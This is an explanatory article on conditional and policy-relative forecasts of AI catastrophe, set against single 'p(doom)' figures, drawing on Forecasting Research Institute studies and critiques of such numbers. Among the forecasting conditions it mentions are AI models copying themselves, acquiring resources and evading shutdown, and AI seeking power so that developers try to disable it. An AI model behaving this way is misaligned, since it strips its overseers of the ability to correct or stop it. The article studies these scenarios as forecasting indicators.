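# Conditional and policy-relative forecasts of AI catastrophe, compared with a single probability of doom

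## What is a conditional forecast of catastrophe?

A conditional forecast of AI catastrophe estimates how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a disaster if a stated event happens first, such as a war between major powers, the arrival of a new level of machine ability, or the passage of a law that requires safety testing. The more familiar headline probability assumes no such event. It is a single number for the chance of catastrophe by some date, all things considered, and people in the field often call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term started among AI researchers and on internet forums and has since reached the newspapers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives two examples. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of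 neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

A probability of AI catastrophe is clear only if its outcome and date are specified, and forecasters choose these so differently that their probabilities are often not estimates of the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that gathers forecasts and studies how to improve them, has used more than one definition. Its report *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked about extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000 at some point before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. FRI's newer dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), uses forecasts from four AI language models and sets the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity. When it launched the dashboard, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*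 (2026), FRI reported a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe on that scale by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a far lower threshold, with harms such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses within five years.

In the usual notation, U is the ultimate question, the distant outcome that matters, and P(U) is the headline probability. If C is some nearer event, the conditional forecast is P(U|C), "the probability of U given C". In FRI's study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts) estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI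 matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The relative risk is the conditional figure divided by the baseline, here 5. A relative risk of 0.5 would mean that the risk is half the baseline if the condition holds.

A policy-relative forecast is a set of conditional forecasts of the same outcome, one for each action under consideration. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* describes these as if/then statements, one per policy option, which a decision-maker can compare with a forecast of the status quo. Saeri and colleagues used the simplest version, with two scenarios, when they surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. In the business-as-usual scenario, where organisations and governments keep their present practices and add no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by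 late 2030. In the scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10%. These forecasts don't include the probability that the mitigations will be adopted, which is needed to combine the two scenarios into a single probability.

### How the branches make up the headline

Let A be the event that a government adopts some policy. Either it does or it does not, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance of catastrophe along one route plus the chance along the other:

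P(U) = P(A) P(U|A) + P(not A) P(U|not A)

This is the law of total probability. The headline probability is an average of the two branch risks, weighted by how likely each branch is. With more than two options, there is one term for each, provided that the options do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

Suppose three forecasters, Ruth, Omar and Ines, all think there is a 30% chance that the policy passes. Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% with the policy and 10% without it, so her overall risk is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%. Omar puts the risk at 7.6% either way. Ines puts it at 0.2% with the policy and 1% without it.

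| Forecaster | Risk with the policy | Risk without it | Headline | Gap between branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2% | 10% | 7.6% | 8 points |
| Omar | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | none |
| Ines | 0.2% | 1% | 0.76% | 0.8 points |

Ruth and Omar appear to agree if we compare only their p(doom) figures, and Ines appears to be the sceptic. But Ruth and Ines agree about the policy. Both think the risk with it is a fifth of the risk without it, while Omar thinks it is useless. This reading assumes that the policy causes any difference in risk between the branches, which a conditional forecast does not by itself establish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers revised, similarly notes that a decision-maker who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little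 about whether a particular action would change that chance.

Ruth and Ines may still vote differently. They expect the policy to reduce risk by the same proportion, but Ruth's baseline is higher, so she expects it to remove eight percentage points of risk while Ines expects it to remove less than one. A sufficiently expensive policy could therefore be worth its price to Ruth but not to Ines.

A headline must lie between its branches, so a person who says 5% overall, 6% with the policy and 8% without it has made a mistake. The headline can also change without any new information about AI. If Ruth hears that the policy's chances have doubled to 60%, her headline falls to 5.2%. Relative risk, as FRI uses it, compares a branch with the headline, not with the opposite branch. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented vaccine figures, in which a vaccinated person is half as likely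 to catch a disease as a person whose vaccination status is unknown. By that measure, Ruth's relative risk under the policy is 2 divided by 7.6, or about 0.26. Comparing her two branches directly would give 0.2.

The identity holds for the beliefs of one coherent person, but it may not hold for a panel's published medians, even if each member's forecasts are coherent. This is because the member who gives the median answer to one question may give a nearly extreme answer to another. A headline probability rebuilt from the panel's median branches will therefore probably differ somewhat from the published one.

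### What the condition can be

Some conditions are indicator events, which the forecast's users do not choose but which would change the forecast if they happened. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director described a project that brought together 22 people with sharply opposed views. The worried group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. One indicator was a declared war of at least a year between major powers by 2030. Another was a finding by an independent evaluator that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. It therefore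 had little value of information for them, because that measure weights the size of a change in the forecast by the probability of the event that would cause it.

An indicator may be evidence of an existing danger without adding to it. For example, FRI asked forecasters about a randomised trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement.

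Other conditions concern how capable AI becomes, or how fast it improves. For AIRO, FRI asks each language model to forecast what the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of AI ability, will be in six months. The model then forecasts the risk of catastrophe again, assuming that the score lands at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which means faster progress than its median forecast. In September 2026, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under that assumption. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) uses the same method for a milder outcome. Its respondents forecast the American economy twice, once unconditionally and once assuming "rapid" AI progress.

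A capability condition can come true sooner than forecasters expect. Most participants in the biological-risk study thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3, which had been built by April 2025, already did. Once a condition holds, the conditional forecast should become the forecaster's overall forecast, setting aside any other developments in the meantime. On the panel's figures, that meant the baseline rose from 0.3% to 1.5%.

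The remaining conditions are actions that someone can take, and they make a forecast policy-relative. The biological-risk study added them to a capability condition. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert expected a 1.25% annual risk of a large epidemic. When the experts also assumed that AI companies had defences against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model past its safety rules) and that the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders, the median fell to 0.4%, close to the original baseline of 0.3%. The useful comparison is between P(U|C) and P(U|C and A), the risk given the same dangerous capability without and with the safeguards. Comparing 0.4% with the baseline would make the safeguards look slightly harmful, because the baseline mostly describes a world where the capability has not arrived.

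Whether a condition counts as an event or an action depends partly on who is using the forecast. War between major powers is an event for an AI company but a decision for the governments involved. Similarly, a jump in AI capability is an event for a public health agency, but the company that trains the model has at least some influence over it.

### Resolution, scoring and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that expert commentators often make predictions too vague for anyone to check. According to Harford, he addressed this by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting for the outcome. Forecasters say a question "resolves" when it is settled as true or false by criteria fixed in advance. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "Major progress in interpretability by 2030", which cannot resolve because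 people could argue indefinitely about what counts as "major". One of their own questions resolves as true if, by 2030, AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or if one of several similarly specific things happens.

Forecasts on resolved questions can be checked for calibration or graded with a scoring rule. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so a 95% prediction should be wrong 5% of the time, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts it. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a person who gives the long-run average for every question can pass it without telling one case from another. Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is in its simplest form the squared difference between the forecast and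 the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not.

Forecasts of extinction are hard to score this way. The deadline is decades away, and if extinction happens, hardly anyone will be left to record it. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 6% would score 0.0036 and one who said 1% would score 0.0001, and we would learn little from so small a difference on a single question. Conditional forecasts have a further difficulty because only one of the conditions is met. If the government adopts the policy, nobody can check the forecast of what would have happened without it.

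Superforecasters are generalists who were chosen for their results in tournaments that Tetlock and others ran on questions that did resolve, not for their knowledge of a subject. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days. Forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead than that. In FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and subject experts gave 6%. Karger conceded in the interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that both groups might be wrong. The case for using language models in AIRO relies on a similar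 inference from accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. FRI found in July 2026 that an AI model had reached parity with superforecasters on its benchmark, but this is only indirect evidence about forecasts of catastrophes decades away.

### The Forecasting Research Institute

Much of the published work on conditional forecasts of AI risk comes from FRI, where Tetlock is chief scientist. FRI runs one-off studies like those above and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes as a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and others. In mid-2026 the panel's experts put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, a third of the AIRO figure.

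FRI wants its forecasts to be useful to policymakers as well as accurate. McCaslin and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers look for informative questions and gather forecasts on them. They then ask experts and skilled forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies might cost, take the answers to policymakers, and use the response to choose better questions. On its *About FRI* page, the institute lists "conditional policy forecasts" among its main activities and says they are meant to identify the most promising policies, with nuclear risk as the example. In the nuclear study *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 and how specific policies would change it. The experts' median estimate of that chance was 5%. FRI describes the AI policy forecasts that accompany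 AIRO as preliminary.

FRI's project page for AIRO presents conditional forecasts as a way to study how capabilities and policies "shape catastrophic risk". Identifying the most promising policy requires reading the forecasts causally in this way, but not every conditional forecast supports that reading. In the conditional-trees interviews, McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links between events to be causal or ask the experts whether they were.

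## What does a single probability of doom tell a decision-maker?

Most of the headline probabilities that reached the public in autumn 2026 came from individuals rather than forecasting studies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day, Hubinger posted on X his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to "solve alignment for superintelligence", which means making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he later said the risk from today's models remained low, and notes that the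 estimate is his own and not Anthropic's.

The press soon altered the forecast. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised it as the chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from the words CBS quoted. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the deadline about six years earlier. Maxwell's added condition turns an overall probability into one branch of a conditional forecast, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the condition was added.

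Hinton gave his 10% to the BBC in the same week, when an interviewer asked whether he shared Hubinger's view. He said it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He also described two possible futures, one in which people learn to handle the dangers in time and one in which they do not (Infobae, *Quizá en 10 años o menos*, 2026). He did not say how likely each future was or how dangerous the second would be.

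In October Hinton gave the Guardian a range of 10% to 20% for extinction in the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained a month earlier that the number was not based on science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything and used a number only to convey that the danger was serious. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. The comparison works because the passenger has one obvious alternative, staying out of the car. A government has many alternatives, and the 10% does not help it choose among them.

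Forecasting studies produced lower figures, mostly for less extreme outcomes. In late September, Harford reported that AIRO's language models estimated the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at under 5%, compared with 8.5% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause. The models also estimated the chances of much smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe small disasters and may learn from them about large ones.

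Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a figure from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, a "one-in-five chance" that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm within five years. The figure appears to come from the survey's business-as-usual scenario, but the opening sentence leaves out that condition.

Even an accurate number can leave out what a decision depends on. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may well have been right, but they had not considered whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, which was what their employer needed to know.

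### The 2022 tournament

People arguing about whether such numbers deserve any weight usually cite FRI's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures for AI are out of date. Specialists in nuclear, biological and AI risk made forecasts alongside superforecasters, and FRI paid participants for persuading one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%.

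The median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, while another quarter gave 12% or more. FRI reported that few participants changed their minds. Later surveys also found disagreement. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites one from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more.

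### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this spread reflects a deeper problem. They start from a principle of liberal democracy, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing open AI models, for instance, also limits everyone who would have used them, and it owes those people a justification. They argue that a probability can provide that justification only if the forecaster can explain where it came from.

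Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. One way is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed reference classes for AI extinction, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but they think none is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

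Another way is to derive the probability from a trusted model. This works for asteroids, although no large one has struck in recorded history. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact must be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

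That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could be good enough to justify trusting it. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event, with one always reporting it and the other reporting 1% whenever it is lower than that. The second forecaster can then overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred falls below 1%, and her score is only slightly worse on those questions.

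If the floor is ε, here 0.01, her average loss over all questions is of order ε³ under the Brier score and ε² under the logarithmic score, another common rule. The effect of luck on an average over N questions shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. For the better forecaster to come out ahead 95% of the time, N therefore has to be of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion questions, under the Brier score and 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score. These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. The conclusion still holds, because no human forecaster answers that many.

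Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the numbers could also be too low, but they set aside the reasons for suspecting this because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. They advise governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

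When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added a preface saying that they approve of numerical forecasts in general and do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. They object that policymakers assume a probability of extinction comes from "a validated model or method", as most published forecasts do, when no such method exists for estimating it.

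This objection also applies to conditional forecasts. An estimate of extinction risk given a treaty has no better reference class than an estimate without one. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the tournament's participants were especially short of quantitative models for what would follow if someone built powerful AI, which is a conditional question. Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on the economy. On their view, a forecaster could earn trust in predicting whether an indicator event will happen, but not in estimating how much that event should change the probability of extinction.

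### Replies

One reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no reference class or validated model behind it. The same reader asked why a policy should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if the risk is high. Both points seem right, and they undermine the advice against restrictions, but they don't refute the demand for justification.

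Who should bear the burden of proof is also open to dispute. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, and has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she also observed that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. If building a dangerous technology imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, its builders should have to justify it too, and they cannot support a low probability of doom any more than their critics can support a high one.

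Karger's defence is more practical. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he compared forecasts of existential risk to surveys of professional economic forecasters, which have recorded expectations about inflation and growth since the 1960s. He said that if people are going to argue about existential risk anyway, it is useful to know how their beliefs change over time, both about the risks and about which policies might work. The parallel is imperfect because economists can compare each year's expected inflation with actual inflation.

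### Separating evidence from ignorance

A probability of 25% may summarise a great deal of evidence or almost none. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to show the difference. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Based on the sides you have seen, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and he calls this figure, 4/6, Plausibility.

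For a catastrophe, he asks for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn applies this to the two groups in Karger's project, whose probabilities of an existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. The worried group's 25% could stand for C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance. It could also stand for C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, which would mean that they had hardly any evidence either way. The two groups could even have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics were about half certain that nothing would happen and the worried group were almost wholly ignorant. Their dispute would then be about the case against catastrophe, and settling it would not require more evidence of danger. Nobody asked the participants the questions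 that would show which reading is correct.

The choice of reading matters when analysts combine experts' estimates. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts' evidence accumulates, and the combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If those percentages instead represent certainty of safety, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

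Lohn concedes that the rules can give paradoxical results and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. He would still ask experts for a probability, but he would also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. A minister could learn from the answers how much the experts know, but not what a given policy would achieve, unless she asked the questions again for each policy.

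### Warnings that defeat themselves

A headline probability also depends on a guess about how people will respond to the danger, which forecasters seldom state. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to avert revolution. Before 2000, many people expected computers to fail when the date changed, and programmers worked to prevent it. Schubert distinguishes a prediction of what will happen from a warning of what will happen unless someone acts. If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, anyone who took the warning for a prediction will think it was wrong.

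In the earlier example, Ruth's headline of 7.6% assumes a 30% chance that the policy passes, with a risk of 2% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Suppose she publishes the headline, and the alarm raises the policy's chances to 76%. By her own estimates, the risk is now 0.76 × 2% + 0.24 × 10%, or about 3.9%. Publishing the headline has made it out of date, but her two conditional estimates haven't changed. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional predictions because they let a forecaster warn of what happens without a response and still predict accurately what happens with one.

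A reader of that essay objected that there is usually a stable headline, meaning a figure that remains true after it is published. One must exist if the true risk varies smoothly with the published figure. Suppose that in Ruth's case publishing 10% would make the policy certain to pass, publishing 0% would make it certain to fail, and its chances rise evenly in between. The stable headline is then about 5.6%. Ruth could publish that and be right, so the paradox disappears. But a legislator who read "5.6%" would not learn that the policy cuts the risk by four-fifths, or that the figure assumes a 56% chance that it passes.

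The hidden assumption also makes low estimates hard to use. A commenter on Hanania's article noted that some optimists may expect governments to ban or curb the technology, in which case their low estimates are no argument against regulation. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI's report on its mid-2026 survey of its expert panel, supports this suspicion. Some respondents doubted that a catastrophe would reach the threshold of killing 10% of humanity because they expected earlier disasters to prompt protective laws.

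Stating the assumption is harder for AI than for some other dangers. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because there would be no AI without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. A "no response" branch therefore needs a description of what companies and governments would keep doing. Some AI researchers give estimates that depend on how much effort goes into safety, but the headlines of September 2026 included no such description.

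### Why the level of risk still matters

A decision-maker still needs the single probability. As the case of Ruth and Ines showed, the same proportional cut in risk is worth more when the baseline risk is higher. Halving a 5% risk removes 2.5 percentage points, while halving a 0.5% risk removes 0.25. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the first cut would prevent 20 million deaths on average and the second would prevent 2 million.

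Headline probabilities also let a government compare AI with other dangers. FRI asked its panel for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030. The median expert forecast was 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15% for one from any cause. FRI also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median share was about two-thirds if progress was rapid and roughly 30% if it was slow. These forecasts are a reason to give AI a good deal of attention, but they don't settle how to divide a budget, since a smaller danger may be much cheaper to reduce.

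The probability need only be accurate enough to show whether the risk is above or below a threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would normally require action. Another commenter on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same response. That is true for a sufficiently cheap policy but may not be for an expensive one, because the benefit depends on the initial risk. Based on the forecasts of the middle half of AI experts in the 2022 tournament, halving the risk would lower it by anywhere from an eighth of a percentage point to six points.

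## How does the conditional-tree method find the events that matter?

A forecaster can make an estimate conditional on any event, but most events would hardly change anyone's view of extinction risk. Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI tested a method for finding events that would, and it published the results in August 2024 as *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from today's estimate and branches on whether each chosen event happens. Every path ends in a revised estimate for the ultimate question, which in this study was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

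### From interviews to questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer explained the task in ten minutes or less and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. Each interviewee then estimated the probability of extinction and looked for events that would raise it. Most interviews followed a single path of increasingly serious warning signs through three dates, initially 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each date, the interviewee brainstormed possible events, chose one, and said how likely extinction would be if it happened.

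An event had to be plausible, meaning that the interviewee gave it at least a 10% chance. This rule excluded alarming events that nobody expects. However, the 10% could be conditional on an earlier event in the same tree, so a whole path could still be very unlikely. A path of three events that each just met the threshold would have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Interviewees described their events loosely, and FRI staff turned the descriptions into questions that could resolve. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI shut many people out of some important administrative part of their lives, and the response was inadequate. This became the question, mentioned earlier, about AI systems that keep people from voting. Voting is one of its five cases, each with its own threshold. In another, AI systems stop at least 1% of a country's population from using their money for a year. The finished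 question leaves out the inadequate response.

The interviews produced 75 questions, many of them similar, and rating each one carefully would have taken too long. Eight superforecasters therefore judged each question in about a minute. Five FRI staff members and collaborators who knew the worried experts well stood in for them, ranking the questions as they thought the experts would. Thirteen of the 75 questions eventually received a full rating.

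For questions resolving by 2030, the stand-ins' rankings were roughly the opposite of the ratings that real experts gave later. To check the screening, McCaslin and colleagues had also kept one question picked at random from those that both groups ranked low. The experts rated that question, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, the second most informative for 2030. Some of the 62 questions that never received a full rating might therefore have been more informative than the ones that did.

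For the full rating, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. They estimated the probability of extinction, P(U), the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of extinction if the event happened, P(U|C). They did not have to estimate P(U|not C) because the other three answers determine it:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The survey software also checked that P(C) times P(U|C) did not exceed P(U), since extinction preceded by the event cannot be more likely than extinction overall. Forecasters often broke this rule at first and had to revise their answers. Eleven experts took a shorter survey of three or six questions each, so only four to six of them answered any one question.

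### How to measure what an event would reveal

Value of information (VOI) is the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change her estimate. McCaslin and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a forecaster moves from an old estimate q to a new estimate p, the divergence is

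D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

It is zero if she does not change her mind and grows as the estimates move apart. If the new estimate is right, D is also the average improvement in her logarithmic score from having made the change. Since she does not yet know whether the event will happen, VOI weights the two possible changes by their probabilities:

VOI = P(C) D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) D(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

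The most informative question possible would be the ultimate question itself. Learning its answer would remove all of the forecaster's uncertainty, which amounts to

−P(U) log P(U) − [1 − P(U)] log[1 − P(U)]

Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects a question to remove. This makes a forecaster who starts at 0.1% comparable with one who starts at 20%.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. She puts the risk of extinction at 5% if it happens and 1.25% if it does not, so her overall estimate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 2%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.0163 for a move from 2% to 5% and 0.0017 for a move from 2% to 1.25%. The question's value of information (VOI) is the weighted average of the two, about 0.0046. Learning whether extinction will happen would have a VOI of 0.098, so the question has about 4.7%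 of the maximum. That percentage is small even though the event would more than double her estimate, but only one question in the study had a higher average among the superforecasters.

### Which questions scored best

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by their average share of the maximum VOI. The table gives some of their results, including one for a question from an existing forecasting site.

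| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters: share of maximum VOI | Superforecasters: relative risk | Experts: share of maximum VOI | Experts: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | 23.2 | not asked | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 13.4 | 1.26% | 1.9 |
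| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 2.5 | 0.64% | 1.2 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 2.4 | 3.00% | 1.4 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 1.9 | 0.18% | 0.8 |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 1.3 | 10.19% | 4.2 |
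| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 0.8 | 14.71% | 1.5 |
| A machine matches graduate students in a test of intelligence (existing site) | 2040 | 0.14% | 1.0 | 4.19% | 1.4 |

McCaslin and colleagues checked whether the interviews had been worth the effort by comparing the 13 new questions with ten from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, chosen mainly for the number of people who had taken part. According to the superforecasters, the most informative of the ten was whether OpenAI would announce by June 2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It scored 0.28%, compared with 6.34% for the best new question. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten.

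Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant (p = .10). The question about a million deaths accounts for about two-thirds of the later questions' combined score, so their advantage depends heavily on it.

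The comparison favours the new method in two ways. First, people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, such as whether an AI will be able to generate a full-length film from a prompt, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that questions designed for high VOI should be expected to score higher on it. Second, the same eight superforecasters had helped to select the new questions by giving the snap judgements, while nobody had screened the existing questions for VOI. Two new questions drawn at random from the low-ranked ones scored only 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best existing questions. The screening may therefore have contributed as much to the new questions' higher scores as the interviews did.

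One person's answer can also determine a question's rank. A superforecaster gave the "shut out" event in the table a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. On those figures, half of the extinction risk lies in futures where the event happens, and the question has 25% of the maximum VOI. The other seven superforecasters' answers give it an average of about 0.5% of the maximum. Leaving out the extreme answer would lower the average for the new 2030 questions from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which is still several times the average for the existing questions.

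McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because one person in a group of eight may represent a larger body of opinion. That is reasonable, but it makes the ranking of the questions unreliable. They found no significant difference between any two questions in either group.

### What experts and superforecasters wanted to know

The experts in the survey put the probability of extinction at 16.8% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Both groups would change their forecasts if an AI shut people out of ordinary life or sought power. The most informative question for the experts was whether, by 2070, there would still be no aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that is broadly as capable as people and reliably does what they intend. The experts thought the absence of aligned AGI would raise the risk of extinction, while the superforecasters thought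 it would slightly lower the risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI.

Questions about physical danger showed the opposite pattern. The question of whether extinction-level pathogens were becoming feasible was among the more informative for superforecasters but among the least informative for experts.

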